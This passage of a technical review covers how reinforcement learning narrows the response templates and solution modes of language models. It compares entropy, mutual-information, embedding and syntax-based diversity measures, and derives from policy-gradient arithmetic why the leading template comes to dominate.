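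The difference for one trace cannot exceed ln P, which is 1.10 nats for three prompts and 2.08 for eight, because the true source contributes at least its own 1/P share to the average. The estimate is therefore small next to the 150 nats of a long response, just as structural entropy was. Spread over 300 tokens, 2.08 nats is 0.007 per token. Wang and colleagues calculate the scores per token, so for monitoring they divide the difference by the spread of the marginal scores across the batch, using a running average of that spread to smooth the curve. The best-performing version also draws traces from all of an agent's turns instead of only the first.

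The method needs no second model or extra rollouts. But Wang and colleagues caution that its results are proxies, because they depend on the prompts in the batch and the scoring model. When the prompts are very different, retrieval is easy, because one number copied from the question may be enough to identify the prompt.

### How well the proxy predicts success

Wang and colleagues compared these measures with task success across runs in which they varied the entropy bonus, the KL penalty and the strength of a filter that favours prompts with varied rewards. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the runs identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The best mutual-information proxy had a correlation of +0.39 with task success. The entropy measures ranged from −0.14 to −0.11, so runs with higher entropy did slightly worse, if anything.

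A correlation of 0.39 is modest. Its square is 0.15, so the ranking by mutual information accounts for about 15% of the variation in the ranking by success. If both measures are roughly normally distributed, choosing the run with the higher mutual information would pick the better of two runs about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Choosing the run with the higher entropy would pick the better one about 45% of the time.

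Part of the correlation may also come from how Wang and colleagues chose the runs. Stronger filtering raised both the proxy and task success, so including filtered runs would produce a positive correlation even if the proxy were only weakly related to task success in other kinds of run. Changing the entropy bonus or the KL penalty mostly shifted entropy and had less effect on the proxy.

Individual runs can contradict the pattern. Wang and colleagues report runs on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, that used different rules for selecting training data. The most successful run solved 45% of the puzzles but had the lowest retrieval accuracy, 36%, while the least successful solved 16% and had the highest, 91%. High retrieval accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy, though these figures come from each run's best-performing step and so provide little information about how the proxy behaves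 over the course of training.

The stronger case for the proxy is that it detects a failure that other checks miss. One such check, which many training systems already log, is format validity, the share of responses that follow the required structure, such as putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. Wang and colleagues found runs in which validity was almost perfect but mutual information was low, meaning that the reasoning inside the tags depended little on the problem.

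### A fixed layout can pass the test

Retrieval accuracy can also stay high while answers converge on one layout, and this matters more for format collapse. The Python functions in Zhao and colleagues' experiments opened with a copy of the question, so anyone could match them to their prompts. Retrieval accuracy would be close to 100% even though every answer had the same layout. Where training made the copying more consistent, this proxy might well have risen as the layout became more uniform.

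Applying both decompositions at once shows why. Let Y again be the whole response and S its template, but let the prompt X vary. The total entropy of the responses then has four parts:

H(Y) = H(S|X) + H(Y|X,S) + I(X;S) + I(X;Y|S)

| Quantity | What it measures | Which monitor includes it |
|---|---|---|
| H(S\|X) | Variety of layout for the same prompt | Token entropy |
| H(Y\|X,S) | Variety within a layout, for the same prompt | Token entropy |
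| I(X;S) | How far the layout depends on the prompt | Mutual-information proxy |
| I(X;Y\|S) | How far the content within a layout depends on the prompt | Mutual-information proxy |

Format collapse removes both the variety of layouts for a given prompt, H(S|X), and the information that layout carries about the prompt, I(X;S). Token entropy includes H(S|X), but it also includes a much larger amount of variety in wording and content. The proxy includes I(X;S), but it also includes the information that content carries about the prompt, and a response that copies the question contains all of that information. Both measures can therefore change little when the layout becomes uniform.

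The remedy is to compute the same quantities on template labels instead of on the text. That means labelling the template of each sampled response, working out the entropy of the labels for each prompt, and comparing it with the entropy of all the labels together. The difference between the two is I(X;S). Suppose there are four equally common kinds of prompt and four templates:

| Policy | H(S\|X) | I(X;S) | H(S) for all prompts together |
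|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all four templates equally for every prompt | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Uses a different template for each kind of prompt | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Uses one template for everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who measured only H(S|X) would conclude that the policy in the middle row had collapsed, though for many purposes it is the best of the three. An assistant that always answers programming questions with code and recipe requests with a numbered list is predictable, but its layout suits the request. Measuring only the overall H(S) would miss the difference between the top two rows, because its value is the same for both. A team that wants several attempts at one hard problem needs the variety in the top row and would get none from the middle policy.

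*The Invisible Leash* (2025) takes a similar approach to final answers. It calculates token entropy and the entropy of the final-answer distribution from the same 32 responses per question, to test whether uncertainty at individual steps goes with variety in the answers. Calculating the second entropy over template labels instead of answers would give an estimate of H(S|X).

### When entropy and diversity move together

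Token entropy may still be linked to diversity. The best evidence for this comes from *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, which describes four GRPO runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B: a standard run, two with entropy bonuses of different strengths, and one with a penalty that pushed entropy down. During training, the researchers also measured how varied the model's responses were on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

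They used two measures of diversity. N-gram diversity is based on the share of word sequences, up to five tokens long, that are not repeats. Its correlation with entropy during training averaged 0.88 over the four runs. Self-BLEU measures how much each response overlaps with the others in sequences of up to four words. With its sign reversed so that higher means more diverse, its average correlation with entropy was 0.79.

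Two quantities that both fall during training will correlate even if they have little to do with each other. But in the run with the stronger bonus, entropy rose in the later stages and n-gram diversity rose with it, so a shared decline can't fully explain the correlation. Token entropy seems to be a reasonable indicator of whether a model's wording is becoming repetitive, at least for a model like this one on mathematics.

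Both measures concern wording, however, and they dilute a change of layout for much the same reason as token entropy does. If the fixed phrases of a template take up 30 of a response's 300 tokens, roughly nine-tenths of the word sequences have nothing to do with the template. The correlations therefore show that entropy tracks diversity of wording, but not whether it tracks variety of layout. *RAGEN-2* found that entropy diverged from another form of variety, but that form was how much responses depend on the prompt, not layout. The case that token entropy can stay nearly flat when layout changes rests mainly on arithmetic, since a template's fixed phrases are a small share of a long response.

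Token entropy is also an unreliable guide to performance. In the same study, its correlation with average accuracy was −0.89 on programming problems, +0.63 on a test of following instructions, and +0.42 on the 2024 AIME. On the other four mathematics tests it was between −0.15 and +0.09. The model was trained only on mathematics, so the two strongest correlations were on tasks outside its training. For the 2024 AIME, an earlier version of *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reported a correlation of −0.23, but it used Pearson's correlation and the published version, which has a positive figure, used a different type.

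Runs with very different entropy can end up almost equally accurate. With standard clipping and four updates per batch, one run finished with an entropy of 0.018 and averaged 45.0% accuracy over five mathematics tests. Another run, with the upper clipping limit raised from 20% to 28%, finished with 30 times as much entropy (0.539) and averaged 44.0%, though its pass@64 was higher, at 73.8% against 71.3%. An engineer comparing the entropy curves would probably have expected a much larger gap between the runs, and would still not have known how many layouts either model used.

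## Measuring variety of structure in sampled answers

Counting the layouts a policy uses requires sampling its answers, as Zhao and colleagues did with their three formats. Measuring structural entropy requires sampling several responses to each prompt in a fixed set, always with the same temperature and length limit, and labelling each response by template. Structural entropy is the entropy of the labels for each prompt, averaged over the prompts.

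Suppose a policy answers the crayon question in four layouts, and training shifts their shares:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Python function | 40% | 90% |
| Python snippet | 30% | 5% |
| Numbered list | 20% | 3% |
| Paragraph | 10% | 2% |
| Structural entropy (nats) | 1.28 | 0.43 |
| Effective number, exponential of entropy | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Effective number, inverse Simpson | 3.3 | 1.2 |

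The last two rows give two versions of the effective number of templates, which is the number of equally common templates that would produce the same variety. The first is the exponential of the entropy. The second is the inverse Simpson index, 1/Σ p(s)², where p(s) is the share of responses with template s. The sum is the chance that two randomly chosen responses share a template, and it rises from 0.30 to 0.81 in this example.

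The two conversions weight rare templates differently. If the policy used functions 90% of the time and ten other templates 1% of the time each, the exponential version would be 1.7 and the inverse Simpson index would be 1.2. The exponential version is therefore more useful to a team that wants to know whether rare templates survive.

*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the exponential version to check that a dataset was balanced, and found that one part had an effective 25.96 scenario types out of 27. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used inverse Simpson for personality questionnaires with five answer options. People effectively used 3.69 of the options per question. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model fine-tuned for role-play, effectively used 1.36 because 84% of its answers were the middle option.

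"Structural entropy" also has a narrower published meaning. *Measuring LLM Code Generation Stability via Structural Entropy* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to the syntax trees of generated programs, which show how the parts of a program nest inside one another. One variant of its measures uses only the tree's shape, and another also includes the names in the code. Two Python functions with different loops would differ on these measures but have the same template label in this report.

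### Small samples underestimate variety

A small sample tends to miss rare templates. With eight responses, there is a 43% chance that the paragraph layout, which has a 10% share, doesn't appear. After training, there is also a 43% chance that all eight responses are functions, which would give an entropy of zero instead of 0.43.

On average, the estimate is too low by about (K − 1)/2n, where K is the number of templates and n the number of responses. For four templates, that is 0.19 nats with eight responses and 0.02 with 64. Comparing 64 responses from the original model with eight from a later checkpoint could therefore make variety appear to fall when nothing had changed.

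The chance that two responses share a template can be estimated without this bias, by counting pairs. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, do this for solutions, and the same formula works for templates:

Σ nₛ(nₛ − 1) / n(n − 1)

where nₛ is the number of responses with template s. If eight responses split 4, 2, 1 and 1, the formula gives 14/56, or 0.25. Squaring the observed shares would give 0.34. Any single estimate can be off, but the pair count is right on average, so a team can average it over many prompts even with only a few responses to each. It should take the average first and convert to an effective number afterwards, because the conversion reintroduces a bias if applied to each small sample.

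### The choice of labels decides the result

If the labels in the example were only "code" and "prose", the shares would go from 70/30 to 95/5, and the effective number (exponential version) would fall from 1.8 to 1.2 instead of from 3.6 to 1.5. If training had replaced every snippet with a function but left the prose alone, the shares under these two labels would not have changed.

Labels can also be too fine. If every distinct opening sentence counts as its own template, 100 responses may well get 100 different labels. The entropy will then be ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, even if the responses all share the same layout.

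d'Aliberti and colleagues show how much this can matter in practice. One of their tasks asks for a program that returns a divisor of each of several numbers, and they compared two trained models by how many distinct solutions each found in eight attempts. At first, 2 and 9 counted as different answers for 18. When the researchers treated such partners as the same, the gap between the models fell from 0.43 solutions to 0.08 on one set of problems and from 0.42 to zero on a harder set.

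An entropy figure is hard to interpret without the rule used to label the answers, and figures from different rules are not comparable. A team can guard against both problems by fixing the rule before training and reporting results at two levels of detail.

### Format markers

The cheapest labels come from markers that a text search can find, such as headings, lists, bold text and code blocks. These features also matter to readers. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate the similarity of 90 pairs of answers, once for what the answers said and once for how they were written. They then checked which of 25 measures tracked the ratings, and separately compared the measures with embedding similarity, a common automatic score for how alike two texts are. For the features of layout, the correlations were:

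| Feature | With human ratings of form | With embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer uses lists | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Density of lists | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Length | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Whether the answer uses headings | 0.39 | −0.02 |

Qiu and colleagues also sampled at least 30 answers per prompt from each of 18 models. On their distance scale for headings, two answers from the same model were 0.08 apart on average, compared with 0.40 for answers from different models. Each model mostly used its own heading conventions, so a mix of answers from several models would look varied even if each model used the same structure every time.

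Markers give little information about the order of an answer's parts, and they can't distinguish one kind of plain prose from another. The "Text" label in Zhao and colleagues' experiments had the same limitation.

### Openings

Many templates have a recognisable first line. Xiao and colleagues had eight models write self-introductions for 1,144 invented people. They took the first sentence from each of 500 introductions per model and replaced names and numbers with placeholders, so "I'm Pierre, 34" and "I'm Ana, 52" would have the same skeleton. Then they calculated the share of introductions with the most common skeleton.

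The share of introductions that use the most common skeleton can reveal repetition that a count of distinct openings misses. Llama-3.1-8B and CoSER-Llama-8B had similar proportions of unique first sentences, 72% and 74%, but the most common skeleton accounted for 2.9% of the first model's introductions and 20.5% of the second's.

If the most common template has share p, the effective number of templates, measured by the inverse Simpson index, must lie between 1/p and 1/p². When p is 90%, the range is 1.11 to 1.23, so p alone nearly determines the effective number. When p is 20.5%, the range is 4.9 to 23.8, and a full count of the templates is necessary.

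What counts as a high share depends on the task. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), the most common four-word story opening made up only 2.7–4.4% of openings for the median model and 22% for the most repetitive one. Emails are much more uniform for good reasons. *SlopBench* (2026) reports that in 474 of 536 combinations of model and email scenario, the most common opening was a greeting to the recipient named in the prompt. Removing headings and greetings before scoring lowered every model's repetition score by 1.2 to 8.7 points.

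Openings also give little information about the rest of the response. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B varied their first sentences about equally. After that, Llama filled the same 11 slots in the same order, from name and family to hobbies and moral principles, while Qwen reordered or dropped parts to suit the person.

### Sentence patterns

Another approach replaces each word with its part of speech. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) defines a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech that recurs in a body of text. Its experiments used sequences four to eight words long. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have the same pattern but share almost no words.

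One study measured the share of texts with at least one common pattern, the number of patterns per word, and how far a compression program could shrink the sequence of tags. The second measure corrects for length, since a longer text is more likely to contain a pattern by chance. About 97% of the film-review summaries written by the model OLMo-7B contained at least one common six-word pattern, and changing the sampling temperature hardly affected this share. Raising the temperature is therefore unlikely to break up such patterns.

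These patterns are much smaller than a layout. A numbered list and a paragraph can contain the same patterns, and a single response can contain dozens, so their frequencies can't be used directly in the formula for structural entropy. Parts of speech also partly reflect content. Qiu and colleagues found that when two answers had more similar mixes of parts of speech, people tended to judge their meanings as more similar.

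### Syntax trees

A parser can compare the structure of code and arithmetic exactly. Shypula and colleagues used this approach to compare programs. In *Where RLOO Stops on Countdown*, a Stanford student project, Gupta applied the idea to arithmetic during reinforcement learning of a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. The model had to reach a target number by combining three or four given numbers. Gupta turned each final expression into a tree, sorted its branches so that 93 + 61 and 61 + 93 matched, and counted the distinct trees among eight rollouts.

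Over 100 training steps, the share of distinct trees fell from 0.87 to 0.59. The effective number of different rollouts, measured by edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into another), fell only from 5.85 to 5.33 out of eight. The expressions became more alike even though the texts containing them still differed. Token entropy also fell in this run, from 0.41 to 0.26, about as steeply as the share of distinct trees.

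The comparison leaves out rollouts without a readable answer, because they have no tree, and these rose from 2% to 26% of the total. The trees also describe only the calculation in the final answer, not the layout of the response around it.

Different trees don't guarantee different solutions either. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that structural variety among generated programs was mostly superficial, and concluded that it may be an unreliable sign of deeper differences.

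### Embeddings

Embeddings avoid the need for labels. The similarity of two responses is usually the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The Vendi score turns these similarities into an effective number. It is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of K/n, where K is the matrix of similarities between all n responses. The eigenvalues replace the template shares. The score is 1 if all responses are identical and n if every two different responses have similarity 0.

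The Vendi score equals the exponential of structural entropy if two responses have similarity 1 when they share a template and 0 when they don't, because the eigenvalues are then the template shares. With real embeddings, the score is usually much lower. Suppose one answer is a function and the other is a paragraph, but both are about Martha's crayons and have a cosine similarity of 0.9. The eigenvalues are then 0.95 and 0.05, and the score is 1.22, even though the answers have two different layouts.

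*Gap Detection* (2026) reports a mean Vendi score of 2.63 for 20 responses per topic. A different similarity function could give a very different score for the same texts, so the score isn't a count of the layouts in the responses.

Switching to another embedding model is a useful check but doesn't solve the problem, because different models can give similar results and still miss layout. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) recomputed three embedding-based measures of diversity with a second model and reached the same conclusion about how a prompt's phrasing affects variety. But Qiu and colleagues also got similar results from three embedding models, including the weak link with lists and headings.

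### Language models as labellers

A language model can apply labels that are hard to express as a text search, such as "states the answer first, then justifies it". *BODHI* used a language model to group continuations by meaning. d'Aliberti and colleagues object that using a model as a judge adds cost to every response and makes the result depend on which responses the judge labels as different.

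Labelling errors also make responses look more varied than they are. If a policy uses one template for everything but the judge puts 10% of responses under a second label, the measured entropy is 0.33 nats and the effective number is 1.4. Checking a few hundred labels by hand would show roughly how large this error is. The judge and its instructions also need to stay the same throughout a run, because a change in either may look like a change in the policy.

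### Reasoning that settles into a few patterns

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, combined several of these methods. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics for 200 steps, once with GRPO and once with DAPO, a variant whose looser upper clipping limit is meant to encourage exploration. At each checkpoint, they sampled 32 responses to each of 300 training prompts and measured three kinds of diversity:

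- Lexical: the share of distinct word sequences, up to five words long, corrected for length.
- Logical: how often one response implies or contradicts another, according to a model trained to recognise such relations.
- Semantic: one minus the average cosine similarity of the embeddings.

All three declined steadily under both training methods. To see which parts of the responses were converging, Zhang and colleagues looked for rigid three-word sequences, meaning those that appeared in at least half of the responses to a prompt. GPT-4o sorted them into restatements of the problem, stock phrases such as "Let's denote the", steps of mathematical logic, and everything else. The logical steps increased fastest. The researchers also counted them for prompts outside the training set:

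| Training step | Rigid logic sequences, prompts used in training | Rigid logic sequences, other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 856 | 840 |
| 100 | 2,240 | 1,684 |
| 150 | 3,817 | 2,639 |
| 200 | 4,673 | 3,476 |

Most of the increase also occurred on prompts the model had never trained on, so memorising particular problems can't fully explain it. But the increase was smaller on those prompts, so a team measuring only training prompts would overestimate the loss of variety on new ones.

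Zhang and colleagues clustered responses by their logical sequences and found two to four clusters for most training prompts, so the responses did not converge on a single solution. About 45% of the training prompts had at most two clusters, compared with 22% of the other prompts.

They turned this pattern into a test of whether a model had trained on a given prompt, called Min-kNN distance. It works as follows:

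1. Sample m responses to the prompt (32 in the main experiments).
2. Compute the edit distance Dᵢⱼ between every two responses i and j, divided by the length of the longer one, so that 0 means identical.
3. For each response, find the distance to its nearest neighbour, NNᵢ = min Dᵢⱼ over all j other than i.
4. Average the k smallest of these distances (k = 10 by default).

Nearest-neighbour distances can detect several tight clusters. Suppose that among four responses, A and B are 0.2 apart, C and D are 0.3 apart, and every other pair is 0.7 apart. The nearest-neighbour distances are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and with k = 2 the score is 0.2. The average distance over all pairs is 0.55, which would suggest plenty of variety despite the two clusters.

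The same feature makes the score a poor measure of how many templates the responses use. Thirty-two responses in five tight clusters can score as low as 32 near-copies of one response. Edit distance also mixes differences in layout with differences in wording and content. The score covers only the first 1,024 tokens of each response.

As a test for training data, Min-kNN distance achieved an average AUC of 0.70 across eight models, with results from 0.57 to 0.80. The best alternative averaged 0.60. AUC here is the chance that a prompt used in training gets a lower score than one that wasn't, so guessing would give 0.50. For the four publicly released models, the training and comparison prompts came from different collections, so differences in difficulty may have raised the AUC. The average was still 0.68 in the four controlled cases. The convergence is therefore probably real, but it is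 too weak to show whether a model trained on any particular prompt.

### Counting different correct solutions

d'Aliberti and colleagues avoided both judges and distance thresholds by choosing problems where a program can identify the solution. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of problem, and the program that checks an answer also determines its solution mode:

| Problem | Two answers are different modes if they have | Average number of known modes, easiest level |
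|---|---|---|
| Colour a network so that linked points differ | Different colourings | 6 |
| Reach a target from given numbers | Different calculations | 5 |
| Write a Python function that returns a divisor of each of four numbers | Different returned values | 229 |
| Solve an equation by choosing operations from a menu | Different intermediate equations | 5 |
| Choose ingredients within dietary limits | Different sets of ingredients | 18 |

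Solution modes and layouts can vary independently. To make 18 from 3, 6 and 9, a model could write 3 + 6 + 9 or 9 × 6 ÷ 3, which are different modes in the same layout. It could also write 3 + 6 + 9 in a list, a paragraph or a Python function, which would be the same mode in three layouts. ModeBench asks for the final answer in a box with no explanation, so its results measure only variety of solutions.

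Accuracy affects the obvious measure of variety, the number of different correct solutions in a fixed number of attempts. Suppose one policy is right a quarter of the time and divides its correct answers evenly between two modes. Another is always right but uses one of the two modes 95% of the time. In eight attempts, the first produces 1.31 different correct solutions on average and the second 1.34, although the second is much more concentrated.

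ModeBench instead uses pairwise correct-mode diversity:

PCMD = 1 − Σ q(c)²

where q(c) is the share of correct answers with mode c. This is the chance that two correct answers are different solutions. It is 0.50 for the first policy and 0.095 for the second. Since 1/(1 − PCMD) is the inverse Simpson index, the effective numbers of modes are 2.0 and 1.1.

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each kind of problem with three methods: GRPO, a variant called Dr. GRPO, and MaxRL, which gives extra weight to successes when they are rare. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. On the Python problems, the model initially solved 73 of 128 test prompts in more than one way, but as few as 22 after training with Dr. GRPO.

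PCMD needs at least two correct answers per prompt, so the averages before and after training may cover different prompts. A test of Dr. GRPO on the colouring and ingredient problems addressed this by sampling 64 new answers per prompt and comparing only prompts that qualified both before and after training. Diversity fell in all 30 training runs, across three models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

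Much larger models also produced few distinct solutions. The seven tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, had effective numbers of modes from 1.17 to 1.47. Across the three easiest levels, they got 99% of answers right once formatting differences were removed, and their average PCMD was 0.23. The most diverse model under 2 billion parameters had a PCMD of 0.57 but solved only 27% of its prompts.

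Sampling more answers helped surprisingly little. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 480 problems 512 times each. On the Python problems, it found an average of 3.8 out of about 222 solutions at the easiest level and 1.3 out of about 355 at the third. On the ingredient problems, it found between five and seven out of 16 or 17.

These figures don't show how much of the concentration comes from reinforcement learning, because the researchers had no earlier versions of the large models for comparison. Some of it comes from the prompt. When the researchers removed guidance about the order of operations from the equation problems, GPT-5.6 Sol found almost one more solution per eight correct answers, but the small models trained with reinforcement learning still found only one.

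## How reinforcement favours the template that is already ahead

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that a reward for correctness determines how much probability should go to correct answers, but not how to divide it among them. The reward therefore doesn't favour one correct layout over another. Even so, d'Aliberti and colleagues saw correct answers become more concentrated in nearly every run. One cause is that the update reinforces a response in proportion to how often the policy already produces it.

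### Two correct templates and a wrong answer

Suppose a policy answers a question correctly with template A 30% of the time, correctly with template B 20% of the time, and wrongly the other 50% of the time. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. The policy stores a logit zᵢ for each of these three options, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zₖ).

Training raises the expected reward, J = Σ pₖrₖ. A small increase in zᵢ raises pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other pₖ at the rate pᵢpₖ. Adding up the effects on J gives

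∂J/∂zᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − J)

Here J is 0.5, so the logits change in proportion to:

- Template A: 0.30 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15
- Template B: 0.20 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10
- Wrong answer: 0.50 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25

Both templates have the same advantage, 0.5, but A gets a bigger push because it comes up more often. The odds of A against B therefore rise, which makes the next push even more unequal. If each update adds exactly these amounts to the logits, the policy develops as follows:

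| Updates | A | B | Wrong | Odds of A against B | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 1.50 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 36% | 23% | 41% | 1.58 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 42% | 25% | 32% | 1.66 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 55% | 28% | 16% | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 65% | 28% | 8% | 2.34 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 84% | 15% | 0.6% | 5.5 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 94% | 6% | 0.06% | 16 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 98% | 2% | 0.005% | 50 | 0.10 |

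The early rows give little sign of collapse. B's share grows for the first six updates because both templates take probability from the wrong answer. Entropy also rises at first, even though it is measured at the choice that is narrowing. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie et al., 2026) shows that raising a token's logit increases entropy if the token's probability is below exp(−H), where H is the current entropy, and that lowering the logit increases entropy if the probability is above that threshold. The threshold here is 0.36. Both templates start below it and the wrong answer starts above it, so raising the templates' logits and lowering the wrong answer's both increase entropy.

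The later rows show how slowly the process finishes. The advantage of a correct answer equals the error rate, so the push weakens as errors disappear. Because the error rate falls roughly in proportion to 1 over the number of updates, the total push grows like the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without bound. Training with exact gradients therefore converges to a single template, but only in the limit. Late in training, ten times as many updates multiply the odds by only about three.

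Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes how fast the policy moves along this path but not the path itself. d'Aliberti and colleagues prove the same for Dr. GRPO and MaxRL in a model of this kind.

### Whether collapse is inevitable

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same equation and draw a stronger conclusion. They argue that maximising expected reward makes the odds between outcomes grow exponentially, and that collapse is inevitable whatever the exploration strategy, regularization or optimization algorithm. (Their remedy divides each reward by the outcome's current share.)

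The example supports part of this, since the leading template eventually takes over completely. But its odds grow exponentially only if the difference in reinforcement between templates persists, and with a correctness reward that difference shrinks as errors become rarer. If the policy makes no errors, the templates' shares don't change.

The result also depends on the algorithm. The natural policy gradient, another standard way of computing the update, changes each logit in this example by its advantage, without multiplying by the probability. Both templates' logits then change by the same amount, so the odds stay at 1.5 however long training lasts.

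Regularization changes the objective, so a result about pure expected reward doesn't carry over. Two toy experiments with regularization gave different results. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both early on but eventually went to the one with 35 paths almost every time. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, used 100 actions and rewarded two separate blocks of 25. GRPO with a KL penalty kept using both blocks at every non-zero coefficient. Plain policy gradients therefore strongly tend to collapse, but reinforcement learning does not always lead to collapse.

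Sinha and colleagues also trained Gemma-3 4B on puzzles with several valid answers. After GRPO with a KL penalty, the model found between 10% and 32% of the valid answers. They do not report the figure for the model before this training, so it is unclear how much the training narrowed its answers.

### Templates that differ in accuracy

If templates differ in accuracy, each one's push is its share multiplied by the gap between its accuracy and the policy's average. A common, mediocre template can therefore get a larger push than a rare, excellent one. Suppose one template has a 45% share and is right 60% of the time, another has a 5% share and is right 90% of the time, and the remaining answers are always wrong. The average accuracy is 31.5%, and the pushes are 0.128 and 0.029, so the worse template gets more than four times the push. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors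 Can Be Beneficial* that a policy can be drawn to a mediocre output in this way and stay near it for an arbitrarily long time.

With only two templates and no other answers, the more accurate one always gains share at first. But accuracy changes during training, and a policy gets more practice in the template it uses more. Suppose template A has a 70% share and is right 20% of the time, template B has a 30% share and is right 25% of the time, and the policy learns to answer correctly in each template separately. With the same step size as before, A's share falls from 70% to 69% over the first five updates. By then A is right 32.0% of the time and B 31.1%, so A starts to gain share. If A had started at 10% accuracy and B at 40%, B would have improved faster from the beginning and taken over.

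This could explain why Zhao and colleagues' policy moved to functions in the run with four passes over the snippet data but to snippets in the run with eight. The extra passes might have made the model improve faster at snippets without much changing the starting shares or accuracies. Nobody has tested this explanation.

### What sampling and shared parameters add

In practice, training estimates the gradient from small groups of rollouts. In about a quarter of groups of eight from the first example, B appears among the correct answers more often than A, and the update moves the odds towards B, so the template that starts ahead doesn't always win. If two templates start level, exact gradients keep them level, but sampling soon puts one ahead, and the feedback then enlarges its lead.

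Because of sampling, training on a single prompt also tends to stall before one template accounts for every response. After 100 updates in the table, only about one in ten groups of 16 would contain a wrong answer, and the rest would be zero-signal groups.

Rare templates are hard to recover. A template with a 2% share is missing from 72% of groups of 16, and whenever it is missing from a group that contains an error, the correct templates that did appear become more likely relative to it. Bigger groups would not fully solve this. Shang and colleagues show that improbable outputs have very little effect on training even with exact gradients, because the softmax multiplies each output's effect on the update by its probability. In a test by d'Aliberti and colleagues, the chance that two correct answers differed rose only from 0.4% to 0.8% when the group size increased from 16 to 24.

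The example treats a template as a single option, but a real template covers an enormous number of responses. With 150 nats of entropy, a typical response has probability around e⁻¹⁵⁰, so its own push is practically zero. The feedback still works on templates because responses share parameters. In Shang and colleagues' equation for the logits, each output also receives the pushes of all other outputs, weighted by how similar their features are, so thousands of different Python functions can reinforce the same opening. If the first token determines the template, the three-option example describes the choice of that token directly.

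Prompts also share parameters. Suppose code works on three-quarters of prompts and prose on the rest, and a single preference, initially 50/50, determines the format for all of them. Accuracy is 50%, and pass@64 is practically 100% because 64 attempts almost always include several in the right format. Training then shifts the preference to code for every prompt, because code works on more of them. Accuracy rises to 75%, but pass@64 falls to 75%. With a separate preference for each type of prompt, both could have reached 100%.

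Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, observed a similar pattern in mathematics. To a first approximation, when the policy trains on one response, the log-probability of another response changes by

learning rate × advantage × (dot product of the two responses' gradients)

A positive dot product means that reinforcing the first response also makes the second more likely. Nguyen and colleagues measured how updates affected the likelihood of correct solutions that the original model had written for other problems, and found that it fell as training went on. Average accuracy rose, but pass@256 fell below the original model's level after about 300 steps. The stronger this interference between two checkpoints, the more pass@k tended to fall. The researchers did not count layouts, but different problems can share a layout especially easily.

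### Growth without an informative reward

Clipping can also add a bias. A rare token can quickly reach the upper limit of 1.2 times its sampled probability. A token with a sampled probability above about 83% can never reach that limit, because 1.2 times its probability would exceed 1, but it can still reach the lower limit. Clipping therefore blocks some increases for rare tokens, while for very common tokens it blocks only decreases. This bias arises only when the policy makes several updates from the same batch. Wang, Xie and colleagues note that clipping has no effect in strictly on-policy training, where the policy being updated is always the one that produced the rollouts.

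The bias matters most when the reward carries no information. When rewards are random, every template has the same expected advantage, so the basic update favours none of them and their shares should drift randomly. Yet Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers containing code from 65% to over 90%. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when training rewarded correct answers. They attribute this to clipping, which favours behaviour that is already common, and the gains were no longer reliable when they removed the effect of clipping.

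The accuracy gain is the more disputed finding. It often failed to appear in other model families, such as Llama and OLMo. *Mirage or Method?* found that such results depend on the model already being good at the task. Qwen may also have seen MATH-500 questions in pretraining, which would make it easier for an uninformative reward to bring out correct answers. None of this explains why code became more common. A template can spread even if the reward does not favour it. With correct rewards, the same model eventually moved back towards prose.

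### The optimum under a KL penalty

So far the calculations have left out the KL penalty, which changes what the policy should converge to. With a penalty of strength β, training maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

where π(y) is the policy's probability of response y and π_ref(y) is the reference model's. Setting the derivative for each response equal to a constant, so that the probabilities still add up to 1, gives

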